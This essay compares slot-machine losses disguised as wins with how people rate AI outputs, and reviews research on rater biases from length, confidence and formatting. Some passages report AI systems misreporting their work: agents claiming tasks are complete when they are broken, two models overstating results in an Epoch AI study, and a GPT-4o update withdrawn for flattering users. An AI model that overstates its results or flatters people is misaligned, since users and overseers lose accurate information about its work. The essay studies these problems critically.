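# How feedback design can make people misjudge an AI system's performance

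## Slot-machine feedback and human ratings of AI

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge the systems' outputs, such as answers, summaries and code. They use these judgements to train new models, to decide which models to release and to show the public that one model is better than another. A rater is anyone whose judgement is recorded, whether a paid annotator, a user who presses thumbs up or a voter on a public comparison site.

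All of this assumes that raters can tell a good output from one that only looks good. Psychologists who study gambling have measured how people fail at a related task. They know the exact result of each slot-machine spin, so they can compare it with what the player believes happened. They have studied in particular the effects of sounds, partial returns and near misses. Whether an AI output can earn a good rating by similar means is less clear and depends partly on how people give ratings.

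### How people rate AI outputs

Much of the paid rating work goes through data vendors. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes a smallish six-week contract worth about $500,000. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions, the ratings arrive in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard more ratings from the early batches than from the late ones. The annotator typically sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some projects also collect scores for single answers, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), but developers mostly train on comparisons, and they often keep only which answer was preferred, not by how much. Lambert explains that developers collect these judgments because people find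 it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Users also rate responses while they use a product. ChatGPT has thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Meta has a model that predicts whether a user will give a response a "love" reaction, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta improved its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues also tracked whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they gave most weight to trained annotators' preferences.

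Public votes come mainly from Arena, a website that began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The models' names appear only after the vote. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and Arena was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed analyses to AI companies and other businesses. The site also hosts unreleased models under codenames, and Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that their choices can influence which of these models move forward.

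Ratings can affect a model's training, the decision to release it, and its public rank. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of the first two. Before a release, the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and their patterns of use. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, partly because these users liked it. OpenAI had also used thumbs data to train the update. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days because it flattered people.

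### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual route from ratings into a model's behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Developers train a language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text.
2. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters say which they prefer.
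3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number, which is higher for answers of the kind that raters preferred.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step commonly rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena also uses to turn votes into rankings. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

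P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The formula does not account for whether the preferred answer was correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen, which may also be wrong.

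The true quality of an output can differ from the rating a person gives it and from the score the reward model gives it. True quality is easiest to determine where there is a ground truth (a correct verdict that someone can establish by a method more reliable than the rating itself, such as running a program against a thorough set of tests). For practical work, the relevant measure is often the net outcome, meaning what the user gained minus everything it took to get there, including the time to check and repair the output. A poem about a goldfish (Lambert's example) may have no ground truth, and then it makes little sense to say that a rater misjudged it.

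Errors can arise between any two of these. A reward model can misrepresent raters because it is trained on only a limited sample of their choices and extrapolates to the rest. Slot machines are relevant to the earlier gap, between true quality and the rating, but not to this problem, which is one of statistics and engineering.

Random error in that gap is fairly harmless. A statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats preference data as noisy and subjective. It describes models that give each annotator a coefficient for how closely their choices follow the underlying order of quality. Careless annotators get a low coefficient, and with enough data their mistakes tend to cancel out, but an error that most raters share does not. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one because the wrong one opens with a confident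 summary. Ten thousand more votes will only make the 70% estimate more precise, and the reward model will learn to score such summaries highly.

Developers also train AI systems on signals other than human ratings. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, they increasingly train on the result of that check. They use AI models as raters too. According to Lambert, academic studies find AI-generated preferences about as good as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The worry about misled raters therefore applies most to work that can't be checked automatically.

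### One spin on a multiline slot machine

A traditional slot machine has one payline, and the player wins only if the symbols along it match. A multiline machine takes bets on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. A player bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines, for a total of 20 cents. Some lines match and the machine pays 15 cents. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays a jingle and an animation much like those that follow a real win.

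Spins that pay something back, but less than the stake, are common. Dixon and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, built a 20-line game modelled on a commercial machine, with 250 spins. The player got nothing back on 168 spins, less than the stake on 49, and more than the stake on 33. Their single-line version, with the same stake per spin and the same long-run payback of 92.4%, had 237 spins that paid nothing and 13 wins. Researchers often ask players afterwards for a win estimate, the number of spins they think returned more than the stake. The correct number for the 20-line game is 33, but a player who counted every payout as a win would say 82.

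Three distortions of this kind recur in the research:

- A *loss disguised as a win* is a spin that returns less than the player staked but that the machine celebrates as a win.
- A *success cue* is a sign that accompanies an outcome and suggests success without being the outcome itself, such as the jingle, or, in an AI output, a confident summary.
- A *near miss* is a losing outcome that looks close to a winning one, such as two jackpot symbols on the payline with the third stopped just above it.

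Near misses and losses disguised as wins overlap, but a loss disguised as a win needs a success cue, while a near miss can work without one. In *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a review of 51 studies, Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) found no sign that sounds or animations accounted for players' responses to near misses; seeing the almost-matching symbols seemed to be enough.

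### The comparison with AI

Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, draws the parallel most fully in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026). "Vibe coding" means having an AI agent write large amounts of code that nobody may ever read. Thomas thinks some of this code is useful, but much of it contains hidden bugs or is too complex to change later, and developers may not find out which they have for hours, weeks or months. In the meantime, they can watch the agent work and the lines of code pile up. Thomas compares these signs to a slot machine's celebratory noises, and the code itself to a loss disguised as a win.

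Thomas argues by analogy and ran no experiment. The essay's main testimony comes from one developer, Armin Ronacher, who felt great about tools he then hardly used. The essay also cites one measurement, a July 2025 finding by the evaluation group METR that developers with AI tools thought they were working 20% faster when they were 19% slower. Those developers misjudged the net effect, but they were using the tools of early 2025, and the gap between estimated and actual speed does not show whether anything like a slot machine's jingle caused the misjudgement.

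In *Just one more prompt*, bensadik likens coding agents to slot machines because the user never knows whether the next prompt will bring something perfect or something broken, and so keeps prompting. A user could feel this compulsion and still judge every output correctly, so compulsion alone does not make ratings inaccurate.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gambling results apply to human ratings of AI. The most serious is that a slot machine displays both the stake and the payout, so a player who mistakes a 15-cent payout on a 20-cent stake for a win could have found the loss by subtracting. A rater who approves a program with a hidden bug may have had no way of knowing about it. This also makes the rater's error harder to prevent, because a slot machine could simply display "−5 cents", whereas someone has to find the bug before any interface can show it. People who misread a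 visible result might do even worse with a hidden one, or they might be more careful if they know it is hidden, and the slot studies don't show which is more likely.

Slot-machine players and paid annotators also have different motives. People play slot machines partly for the excitement, and the 153 regular players in Dixon and colleagues' study received a $25 gift card plus their winnings whether or not they counted correctly. Annotators are paid to judge and have instructions to follow. This difference weakens the comparison only for paid annotators, since users and voters rate for free. Even for professional annotators, Lambert lists as open questions whether they follow their instructions or their own values, and whether repetitive labelling shifts their preferences. Instructions can also make appeal the criterion, as at Meta, where Nie and colleagues had annotators rank responses by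 how engaging they were.

Slot studies and AI ratings also differ in the unit of judgement. In many slot studies, players give one count after 200 or more spins, so a wrong count may reflect a blurred memory of the session more than a mistake about any one spin. Most AI ratings concern one output, or one pair, still on the screen. Dixon and colleagues do offer some evidence about single spins. Using a sensor hidden under the button, they found that players pressed it about as hard after a loss disguised as a win as after a small win. But harder pressing is a sign of arousal, and a player can be excited by a spin while knowing that it lost money. A developer's general impression of a coding tool after a month of use is probably a closer match to a slot player's count than a rating of one output is.

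### Three questions for each distortion

A distortion matters to AI ratings only if it changed players' judgement in the slot studies, not just their pulse or enjoyment. It must also have a recognisable counterpart in AI outputs, and someone must have shown that this counterpart affects people's ratings.

The evidence on the first question is strongest for losses disguised as wins. Barton and colleagues found five studies in which players overestimated how often they had won. Thomas's essay only describes an AI counterpart, in which an agent completes part of a task, leaves the user with more repair work than the result is worth, and reports success. To answer the third question, an experimenter would have to show raters the same partial result with and without the report of success.

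The slot-machine evidence is thinner for success cues, with two studies in the review linking sound effects to inflated win estimates, but the evidence from AI is better. Lambert names length and formatting among the known biases in preference data. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, and Arena offers "style control", a statistical adjustment to its rankings. These corrections suggest that such features influence raters, but they don't show that the raters were wrong, since a longer or better organised answer is sometimes the better answer. Showing that a cue misleads people requires varying it while keeping the correctness of the answer the same.

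The case for near misses is the weakest. Of the four studies in Barton and colleagues' review that dealt with the perception of winning, two found that players reported more wins, and the other two found that players described or rated near misses as closer to wins than to losses. Most of the studies that asked about feelings found that near misses were unpleasant, which could lower a rating as easily as raise it. AI outputs that almost work are common, but they differ from a slot machine's near misses. Two jackpot symbols out of three are worth nothing and bring the next jackpot no closer, whereas a program with one wrong line may take only a minute to fix, so a rater may be right to give it partial credit. It would be a mistake to give the same credit to a program that looks one line from working but needs rewriting, and the slot studies include no comparable outcome.

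## Partial success that is presented as success

Most of what psychologists know about losses disguised as wins (disguised losses, for short) comes from one laboratory, at the University of Waterloo. Its researchers used a freedom-of-information request to get the design documents of a commercial slot machine, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, then worked through all 259,440,000 possible results of a spin. A player can bet on up to 15 lines, and the mix of results depends heavily on how many they choose:

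| Lines played | Real wins | Disguised losses | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

When a slot machine player bets on six or more lines, disguised losses outnumber real wins. Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2011), in *The maximum rewards at the minimum price*, showed that putting the minimum bet on every line leaves the long-run payback unchanged but makes rewards more frequent. In one commercial game they simulated, celebrations followed 15% of spins with one line in play and 48% with twenty, while real wins rose only from 15% to 18%.

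Slot machine players prefer to bet on many lines at once. In *Upping the Reinforcement Rate by Playing the Maximum Lines*, Templeton, Dixon and colleagues (2015) recorded 83 people playing two commercial slot machines. The players bet on the maximum number of lines on more than 70% of spins, and on a single line on fewer than 6%.

### Bodily reactions

The 2010 experiment used a real Lobstermania machine and 46 students who had not played a slot machine in the past year. They bet $3.75 a spin across all 15 lines in two 15-minute sessions, with $200 that the researchers supplied. Electrodes on two fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a standard sign of arousal. In the 40 students with usable recordings, disguised losses raised skin conductance about as much as wins did, and both raised it significantly more than plain losses. Heart rate, however, slowed most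 after real wins, a reaction that psychologists associate with taking in new information, and did not show this extra slowing after disguised losses.

Dixon and colleagues suggested that people will interpret an outcome as a win if it feels like one. This was a guess about judgement based on skin conductance, a measure of sweat, and later experiments in the same laboratory cast doubt on that measure. In a doctoral thesis, *The Player and The Machine*, Graydon (2017) recorded skin conductance in 132 people who already played slot machines. Their response to disguised losses fell between their responses to wins and to plain losses, and did not differ significantly from either. In a further experiment with 68 players, Graydon found no significant difference even between real wins and plain losses.

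How hard players press the button, which the laboratory's 2017 study used as a sign of arousal, is no more reliable. Graydon's 132 players pressed hardest after plain losses, and the 68 players showed no significant difference in force.

*The allure of multi-line games in modern slot machines* (Dixon, Graydon and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 102 gamblers played 250 spins on one line, at 1 cent a spin, and 250 spins on 20 lines, at 20 cents a spin. A payout of 2 cents is a 1-cent profit in the first game and an 18-cent loss in the second. People usually wait a little longer before the next spin after a rewarding outcome, and these players waited at least as long after the 18-cent loss as after the 1-cent profit.

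This equivalence holds only for small wins. In Graydon's experiment with 132 players, the average pause was 2.5 seconds after a plain loss, 3.1 after a disguised loss and 7.7 after a win, counting wins of every size. By this measure, disguised losses are much closer to plain losses than to wins. Longer pauses can also come from the jingles, which last longer for bigger wins. A player who waits for the jingle to finish will pause longer whatever they believe about the result.

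### Asking players whether they won

Asking players directly is more informative. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, Jensen, Dixon and colleagues (2013) had 47 novices play 200 spins on a real machine, on either three lines or six. Disguised losses made up 3.8% of spins on three lines and 10.7% on six. Players gave higher win estimates on six lines, although real wins were about as common on both. The researchers then asked players to think aloud and classify each spin as a win or a loss. When a disguised loss came up, 82.5% called it a win, and 61% did so without any sign of doubt.

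In that experiment, players used a real machine, so each had a different run of luck. Jensen (2011), in *Winning While Losing on Multiline Slot Machine Games*, had already avoided this problem by using a simulator that gave both games the same number of real wins and the same payback. Players still remembered winning more often in the game with more disguised losses. The 102 gamblers in the 2014 study showed the same pattern, estimating their wins accurately for the one-line game, which can't produce disguised losses, and overestimating them for the 20-line game.

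Experience seems to offer little protection. Graydon's 132 players had all used slot machines in the past year, and before playing they watched a seven-minute tutorial that pointed out the counters for the amount bet and the amount paid. At the end they classified ten more spins, two of which were disguised losses. Seventy percent classified both losses as gains, as did 71% in the experiment with 68 players. This suggests that professional annotators may not learn to recognize a misleading presentation simply by doing a lot of annotation, though slot players, unlike annotators, have no supervisor who checks their answers.

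The wording of the question is a weakness. Graydon asked whether players had "gained" or "lost" credits on each spin, and a disguised loss does pay out some credits, so a player could answer "gained" while knowing that the stake was larger. The win estimates avoid this ambiguity because Graydon asked on how many spins players had won more than they wagered, and players still overestimated the number.

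Nearly all of this evidence comes from the same research group. In the review by Barton and colleagues, 81% of the studies of disguised losses were Canadian. At least one outside study, the Australian-funded *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation* (Myles, Bennett and colleagues, 2023), found the effect in a large online sample.

### One easy cue for a complicated display

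Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, use research on categorisation to explain why many players never compare the payout with the stake. When a sorting task is complicated, people look for a single feature to sort by, because that is faster than using several. Watching the reels on a multiline machine helps little, because winning symbols can lie in a straight row, in a zigzag or scattered over the screen, but the celebration is hard to miss. A player who treats celebration as a win and silence as a loss will classify every real win and every plain loss correctly, and will be wrong only about disguised losses.

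The rule is usually right, which may be why players keep using it. On Lobstermania with 15 lines, it correctly classifies about 82% of spins (14.2% are real wins and 67.4% are plain losses). But 56% of the spins it labels as wins are losses. A player who checked a few spins at random would mostly find that the rule held. Game designers know about the effect. Dixon and colleagues' 2010 paper quotes one who described players "putting 25 in and winning 15 back" while feeling that they were winning all the time.

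If players mistake disguised losses for gains because they rely on the wrong cue, pointing them to a better one should help. Graydon tested this with students who had played a slot machine at most once in the past year. Before playing, each student watched one of two animations, each three to four minutes long. One explained that disguised losses are losses, despite how they look and sound. The other, shown to a comparison group, dealt with myths about the button that stops the reels. In practice spins afterwards, 16 of the 26 students in the comparison group classified disguised losses as gains, compared with none of the 29 who had seen the explanation. In other experiments, changing the machine's sounds also shifted players' estimates of their wins, which fits the idea that they rely on a single cue.

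The animation may only have taught students what the experimenter meant by "gained". The students' win estimates are a better guide because the question asking for them explicitly stated the comparison with the stake.

### The share of disguised losses that players count as wins

A simple formula turns a win estimate into a measure of the error. Let W be the number of true wins, L the number of disguised losses, and m the share of disguised losses that a player counts as wins. Then

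win estimate = W + mL, so m = (win estimate − W) / L.

If m is 0, the player saw through every disguised loss, and if m is 1, the player counted them all as wins.

In Graydon's experiment with the animations, each student played 200 spins on nine lines, with 19 real wins and 46 disguised losses. The comparison group estimated 45.96 wins on average, which gives

m = (45.96 − 19) / 46 ≈ 0.59.

The students who had seen the explanation estimated 24.14 wins, so for them m is about 0.11.

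The first figure is suspiciously close to the result from the practice spins, where 16 of 26 students (62%) called disguised losses gains. But the formula assumes that players count every real win, never count a plain loss, and have no general tendency to guess too high. Graydon's data can be used to check these assumptions, because the same students also played 200 spins on three lines, with 19 real wins and only 4 disguised losses. Under the formula, nobody should have estimated more than 23 wins in that game. The comparison group's average estimate, calculated from Graydon's test statistics, was about 30.

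So these students overestimated their wins even when there were hardly any disguised losses to confuse them. If this general overestimate was equally large in both games, it disappears when one game is subtracted from the other:

m = (46 − 30) / (46 − 4) ≈ 0.4.

For the students who had seen the explanation, the same subtraction gives a value close to zero. Disguised losses therefore do have an effect, but it is about a third smaller than the simple formula's estimate.

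Even 0.4 is an average over people who behaved very differently. Graydon found that no student labelled disguised losses as gains in one practice session and as losses in the other, so some students probably counted most of them as wins and others counted hardly any. The group was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the simple figure of 0.59 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.90.

### What players choose and when they stop

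Ratings of AI systems often feed into a choice between products, so it matters whether disguised losses make people choose a worse game. Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, put four games on one screen and let 33 students divide 100 spins among them. Two games paid back 115% of the money staked over 100 spins and two paid back 85%. One game of each pair had 14 disguised losses and the other had none, and all four had 19 real wins. The students then picked a game to continue with:

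| Game | Share of students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Pays 115%, with disguised losses | 58% |
| Pays 115%, without | 24% |
| Pays 85%, with disguised losses | 15% |
| Pays 85%, without | 3% |

Of the two profitable games, more students chose the one with disguised losses. Disguised losses did not lead most students to choose a losing game, since more than four in five chose a game that paid 115%. There was no significant difference in choices between the two losing games. Students gave the losing game with disguised losses a lower average rating (30 out of 100, against 41), though this difference narrowly missed significance too. To keep the payback equal, the researchers had to make the real wins larger in the games without disguised losses, so students who chose a game with disguised losses may have preferred many small payouts to a few large ones.

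These results suggest that misleading feedback may affect which option people choose when the options are similar in value, but may not hide a large difference. That would still matter for AI, where a company may be choosing between two model versions of nearly equal quality.

*Gambling despite financial loss* (Graydon, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) examines when the 132 players from the skin-conductance experiment stopped gambling. Each player started with $20 and played 100 spins, with 19 real wins and either 5, 12 or 27 disguised losses, and finished with $23. They could then continue for as long as they liked. After one more small win, every spin lost, and the researchers counted how many spins each person played before quitting.

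Players at higher risk of a gambling problem continued longest if they had played the game with 12 disguised losses. Scarfe and colleagues repeat the team's explanation for this "sweet spot", which is that a moderate number of disguised losses breaks up the long runs of silence, but players notice the trick when there are too many, because they hear constant celebration while their balance keeps falling.

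Some evidence supports this. Templeton and colleagues found that players overestimated their wins on both machines, but by more on the one where 18% of spins were disguised losses than on the one where 30% were. Graydon tested the idea more directly in a thesis. After the game with the most disguised losses, 39% of players classified at least one of the two test spins correctly, compared with about 26% after each of the other games. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

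A cautious reader might not put much weight on the sweet spot itself, because only 24 of the players were at higher risk, and about seven were left for each game after Graydon removed outliers. The 53 players without any gambling problem instead continued longest after the game with the fewest disguised losses, which also had the largest real wins. Those wins may have attracted them. Graydon mentions another possibility for the higher-risk players, that a stream of tiny payouts makes a big win seem less likely.

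Persistence is only an indirect sign of misjudgement. Leino and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical real-world study of losses disguised as wins*, examined 2,035,339 bets that 8,636 people made on a single day and found that people were more likely to keep betting after a disguised loss than after a plain one. They might have believed they had won, or they might have known they had lost 5 cents instead of 20 and found that easier to bear.

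### An AI task that costs more than it saves

When an AI agent reports a partly finished task as done, the user has put in time, and their benefit is the work they no longer have to do.

Suppose a programmer needs to import customer records from a spreadsheet into a database, which would take 60 minutes by hand. The programmer spends 5 minutes writing instructions for an AI agent, which soon reports that the import works and all tests pass. The import does work for ordinary records, but it merges any two customers who share a name. The programmer takes 20 minutes to discover this and another 50 to fix it, because the agent has organised the database around names.

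| Minutes | As it seems when the report arrives | After checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Work saved | +60 | +60 |
| Writing instructions | −5 | −5 |
| Checking | 0 | −20 |
| Repair | 0 | −50 |
| Net outcome | +55 | −15 |

A thumbs up given at the time of the report reflects the middle column. If the repair had taken 20 minutes, the user would have saved 15 minutes overall and the thumbs up would have been deserved, even though the report was just as wrong. A disguised loss therefore requires both an overstated report and more time lost than saved. Partial work is not enough to cause one, because an agent that openly lists what it failed to do saves the user most of the search for the fault.

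The single-cue account readily applies here. Several hundred lines of unfamiliar code are harder to read than a slot machine's display, while a closing message that the task is complete is very easy to read. If such messages are usually true, relying on them is sensible, but it fails in just the cases where the user needs a warning. If the sweet-spot explanation is right, more reliable agents could leave users less able to spot the remaining failures, because a user whose agent overstates half its results will soon stop believing it, but one whose agent overstates one result in twenty may not.

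### Measurements of AI-assisted work

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the net effect of AI help is the METR trial that Thomas cites. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but METR found that it had increased their time by 19%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they thought they had needed 48 minutes when they had needed 71.

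This looks like a disguised loss, but the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often recognised a bad output when they saw one. They may instead have forgotten how much time they had spent on the rejected suggestions, which is a different mistake from that of a slot player who takes a 15-cent payout for a win.

The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The 2025 result is still good evidence that experienced people can badly misjudge their own speed, but it is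 no longer a reason to assume that someone who feels faster with AI is wrong.

*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Anyone who judges AI's usefulness by the amount of code will therefore overestimate how much finished software it leads to. But the gap doesn't prove that the extra code was bad, because releases also depend on testing, decisions about what to sell and other work that AI may not have sped up.

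The other study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. If much of the new code had only looked finished, that share should have risen. This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that the apparent gains from AI coding are mostly disguised losses.

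The figure for reverted changes doesn't settle the matter, because reverting is a drastic remedy. Developers often repair faulty code by submitting another change, which then looks like additional output in a count of changes. The figure also leaves out time, so a firm could revert no more of its code than before and still spend longer checking it.

None of these studies isolates the agent's own report, which corresponds to the jingle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, comes closer. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems and compared their results with those of a recent human method that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

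This is a small gain presented as a big success on one demanding research task. It doesn't show how often agents overstate their results in everyday work, or how often users believe them. Epoch AI's researchers were unusually well placed to notice the overstatement because they already knew how large a gain was possible. Someone who asks an agent for a new method usually has no such figure to compare the result with.

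## Sounds, formatting, confidence and other signs of success

To isolate the jingle's contribution to a disguised loss, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, gave 96 gamblers the same outcomes with and without sound. They recruited most of the gamblers at the entrance to a slots venue in Ontario. Each gambler played two blocks of 200 spins on a nine-line simulator, at 9 credits a spin. Both blocks contained the same 28 wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 plain losses. In one block, every payout came with a rolling sound and a jingle lasting 1.5 to 12 seconds. In the other, the sound was off but the visual celebration stayed.

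Afterwards the gamblers estimated how many spins had paid them more than they wagered. The average estimate was 36 for the block with sound and 33 for the silent one. The true number was 28, so they overestimated by about 29% with sound and 18% without. Dixon and colleagues give 24% and 15%, apparently because they divided both errors by 33, the estimate for the silent block, instead of by 28. The game had equal numbers of wins and disguised losses, so m, the share of disguised losses that players count as wins, is also 0.29 with sound and 0.18 without. Both values are well below the 0.59 for Graydon's untrained students.

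Sound therefore accounts for only three of the eight surplus wins. The animations probably explain some of the other five, but there was no block without animations to confirm this. Graydon's three-line game also suggests that people overestimate their wins somewhat even when little misleads them.

The gamblers made these errors even though the screen showed the stake and the payout throughout. But after a disguised loss, the digits on the payout counter flashed upwards just as they did after a win, so the number players could have used to notice the loss was presented as part of the celebratory feedback.

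Of the 91 gamblers who stated a preference, 66 (72.5%) preferred the block with sound, and 42 of these gave the sound as their reason. Only five others said they thought they had won more. Most of them may have just liked the noise, which is not a mistake. Most AI ratings are ambiguous in the same way, because a rater who prefers a well-formatted answer may enjoy reading it without believing it is more accurate.

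### When a success cue is informative

In this experiment, exactly half of the celebrations marked real wins. Success cues in AI outputs can be more reliable. A cue helps a rater if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and it sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Then

P(correct, given a confident tone) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

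If a model's answers are correct 80% of the time overall but only half the time when they sound hesitant, a rater who treats hesitation as a warning will judge them better than one who ignores it. If the developer then trains the model to sound confident in every answer without making it more accurate, a confident answer will be correct only 80% of the time, which is less often than before. A rater who trusts a confident tone as much as before will now overestimate how often the model is right.

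If adding a cue to identical content raises ratings, the experiment shows that raters use the cue, but not that they would be better off ignoring it. To show that, the experimenter also needs to know which answers are correct and check whether the cue makes raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Few studies of AI outputs do this.

### Length and density

The cleanest experiment on length used models that are now long out of date. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The answer stayed the same, but some people saw a long explanation (typically around 100 words), some saw a short one, and some saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

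Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as if length made no difference. They also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most participants knew little about the subjects, though, and an expert might have found the mistakes in a longer explanation.

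A newer experiment did use experts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*JudgmentBench*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents to three standards, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Practising lawyers compared the documents in pairs and chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. But the document written to the higher standard was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs.

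To separate the two, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part Q that goes with quality and a part L that goes with length. Reversing the lengths should change only the sign of L:

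50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, so L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0.

By this estimate, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better documents was associated with length. The calculation assumes that rewriting the documents only made them longer, which is doubtful, since a model writing 800 more words may well add useful analysis. Yang and colleagues make this point and don't call all of L a bias.

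The size of the difference in length seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the higher standard 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs closest in length and 66% in the quarter furthest apart. This is consistent with lawyers treating "longer" as a yes-or-no cue, as gamblers seem to treat a slot machine's celebration, but also with their responding to something other than length.

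In public votes, extra length appears to make up for some inaccuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025, using an AI model to score each response's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. When two responses have the same score and style, one that is a standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long, judging by the spread of lengths in the data) wins 60% of the time. A response scoring 10 beats an otherwise identical one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. Their estimates imply that a long response scoring 6 would win about half the time against a much shorter one scoring 10.

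Voters did care about accuracy. They chose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of cases and almost never chose one scored 0. The small effect near the top of the scale may be partly due to errors by the AI judge, which would make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are. The accuracy score also doesn't measure completeness, which is the main reason to want a longer answer.

A French study of similar size, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), found a much weaker association with length. It analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. An answer one standard deviation longer had only 8% higher odds of winning, which turns an even chance into 52%. The increase was 45% among short answers and 6% among long ones. Adding a paragraph to a two-line reply often makes it more useful, so this pattern fits voters who want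 enough information at least as well as it fits voters who are fooled by length.

Density is harder to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues counted the different words in each 50-word stretch of an answer. Answers with a more varied vocabulary won more often, by about 54% to 46% for a difference of one standard deviation, and this measure was almost uncorrelated with length. The varied vocabulary might reflect impressive wording, or specific facts and technical terms that made the answers better.

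Raters may also rely on easier cues when the material is dense. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators relied more on surface features as tasks became denser and more demanding over three rounds. The researchers also changed the rating form between rounds, so the difficulty of the tasks may not be the cause.

One small experiment suggests that people catch errors more often in medium-length AI answers than in short or long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 AI answers, seven of them wrong, to critical-thinking questions. The false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judged correct, was about 75% for short answers, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. But each question had only one answer, so each rate is based on two or three wrong answers, and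 some of those errors may have been easier to find regardless of length.

### Headings, lists and bold text

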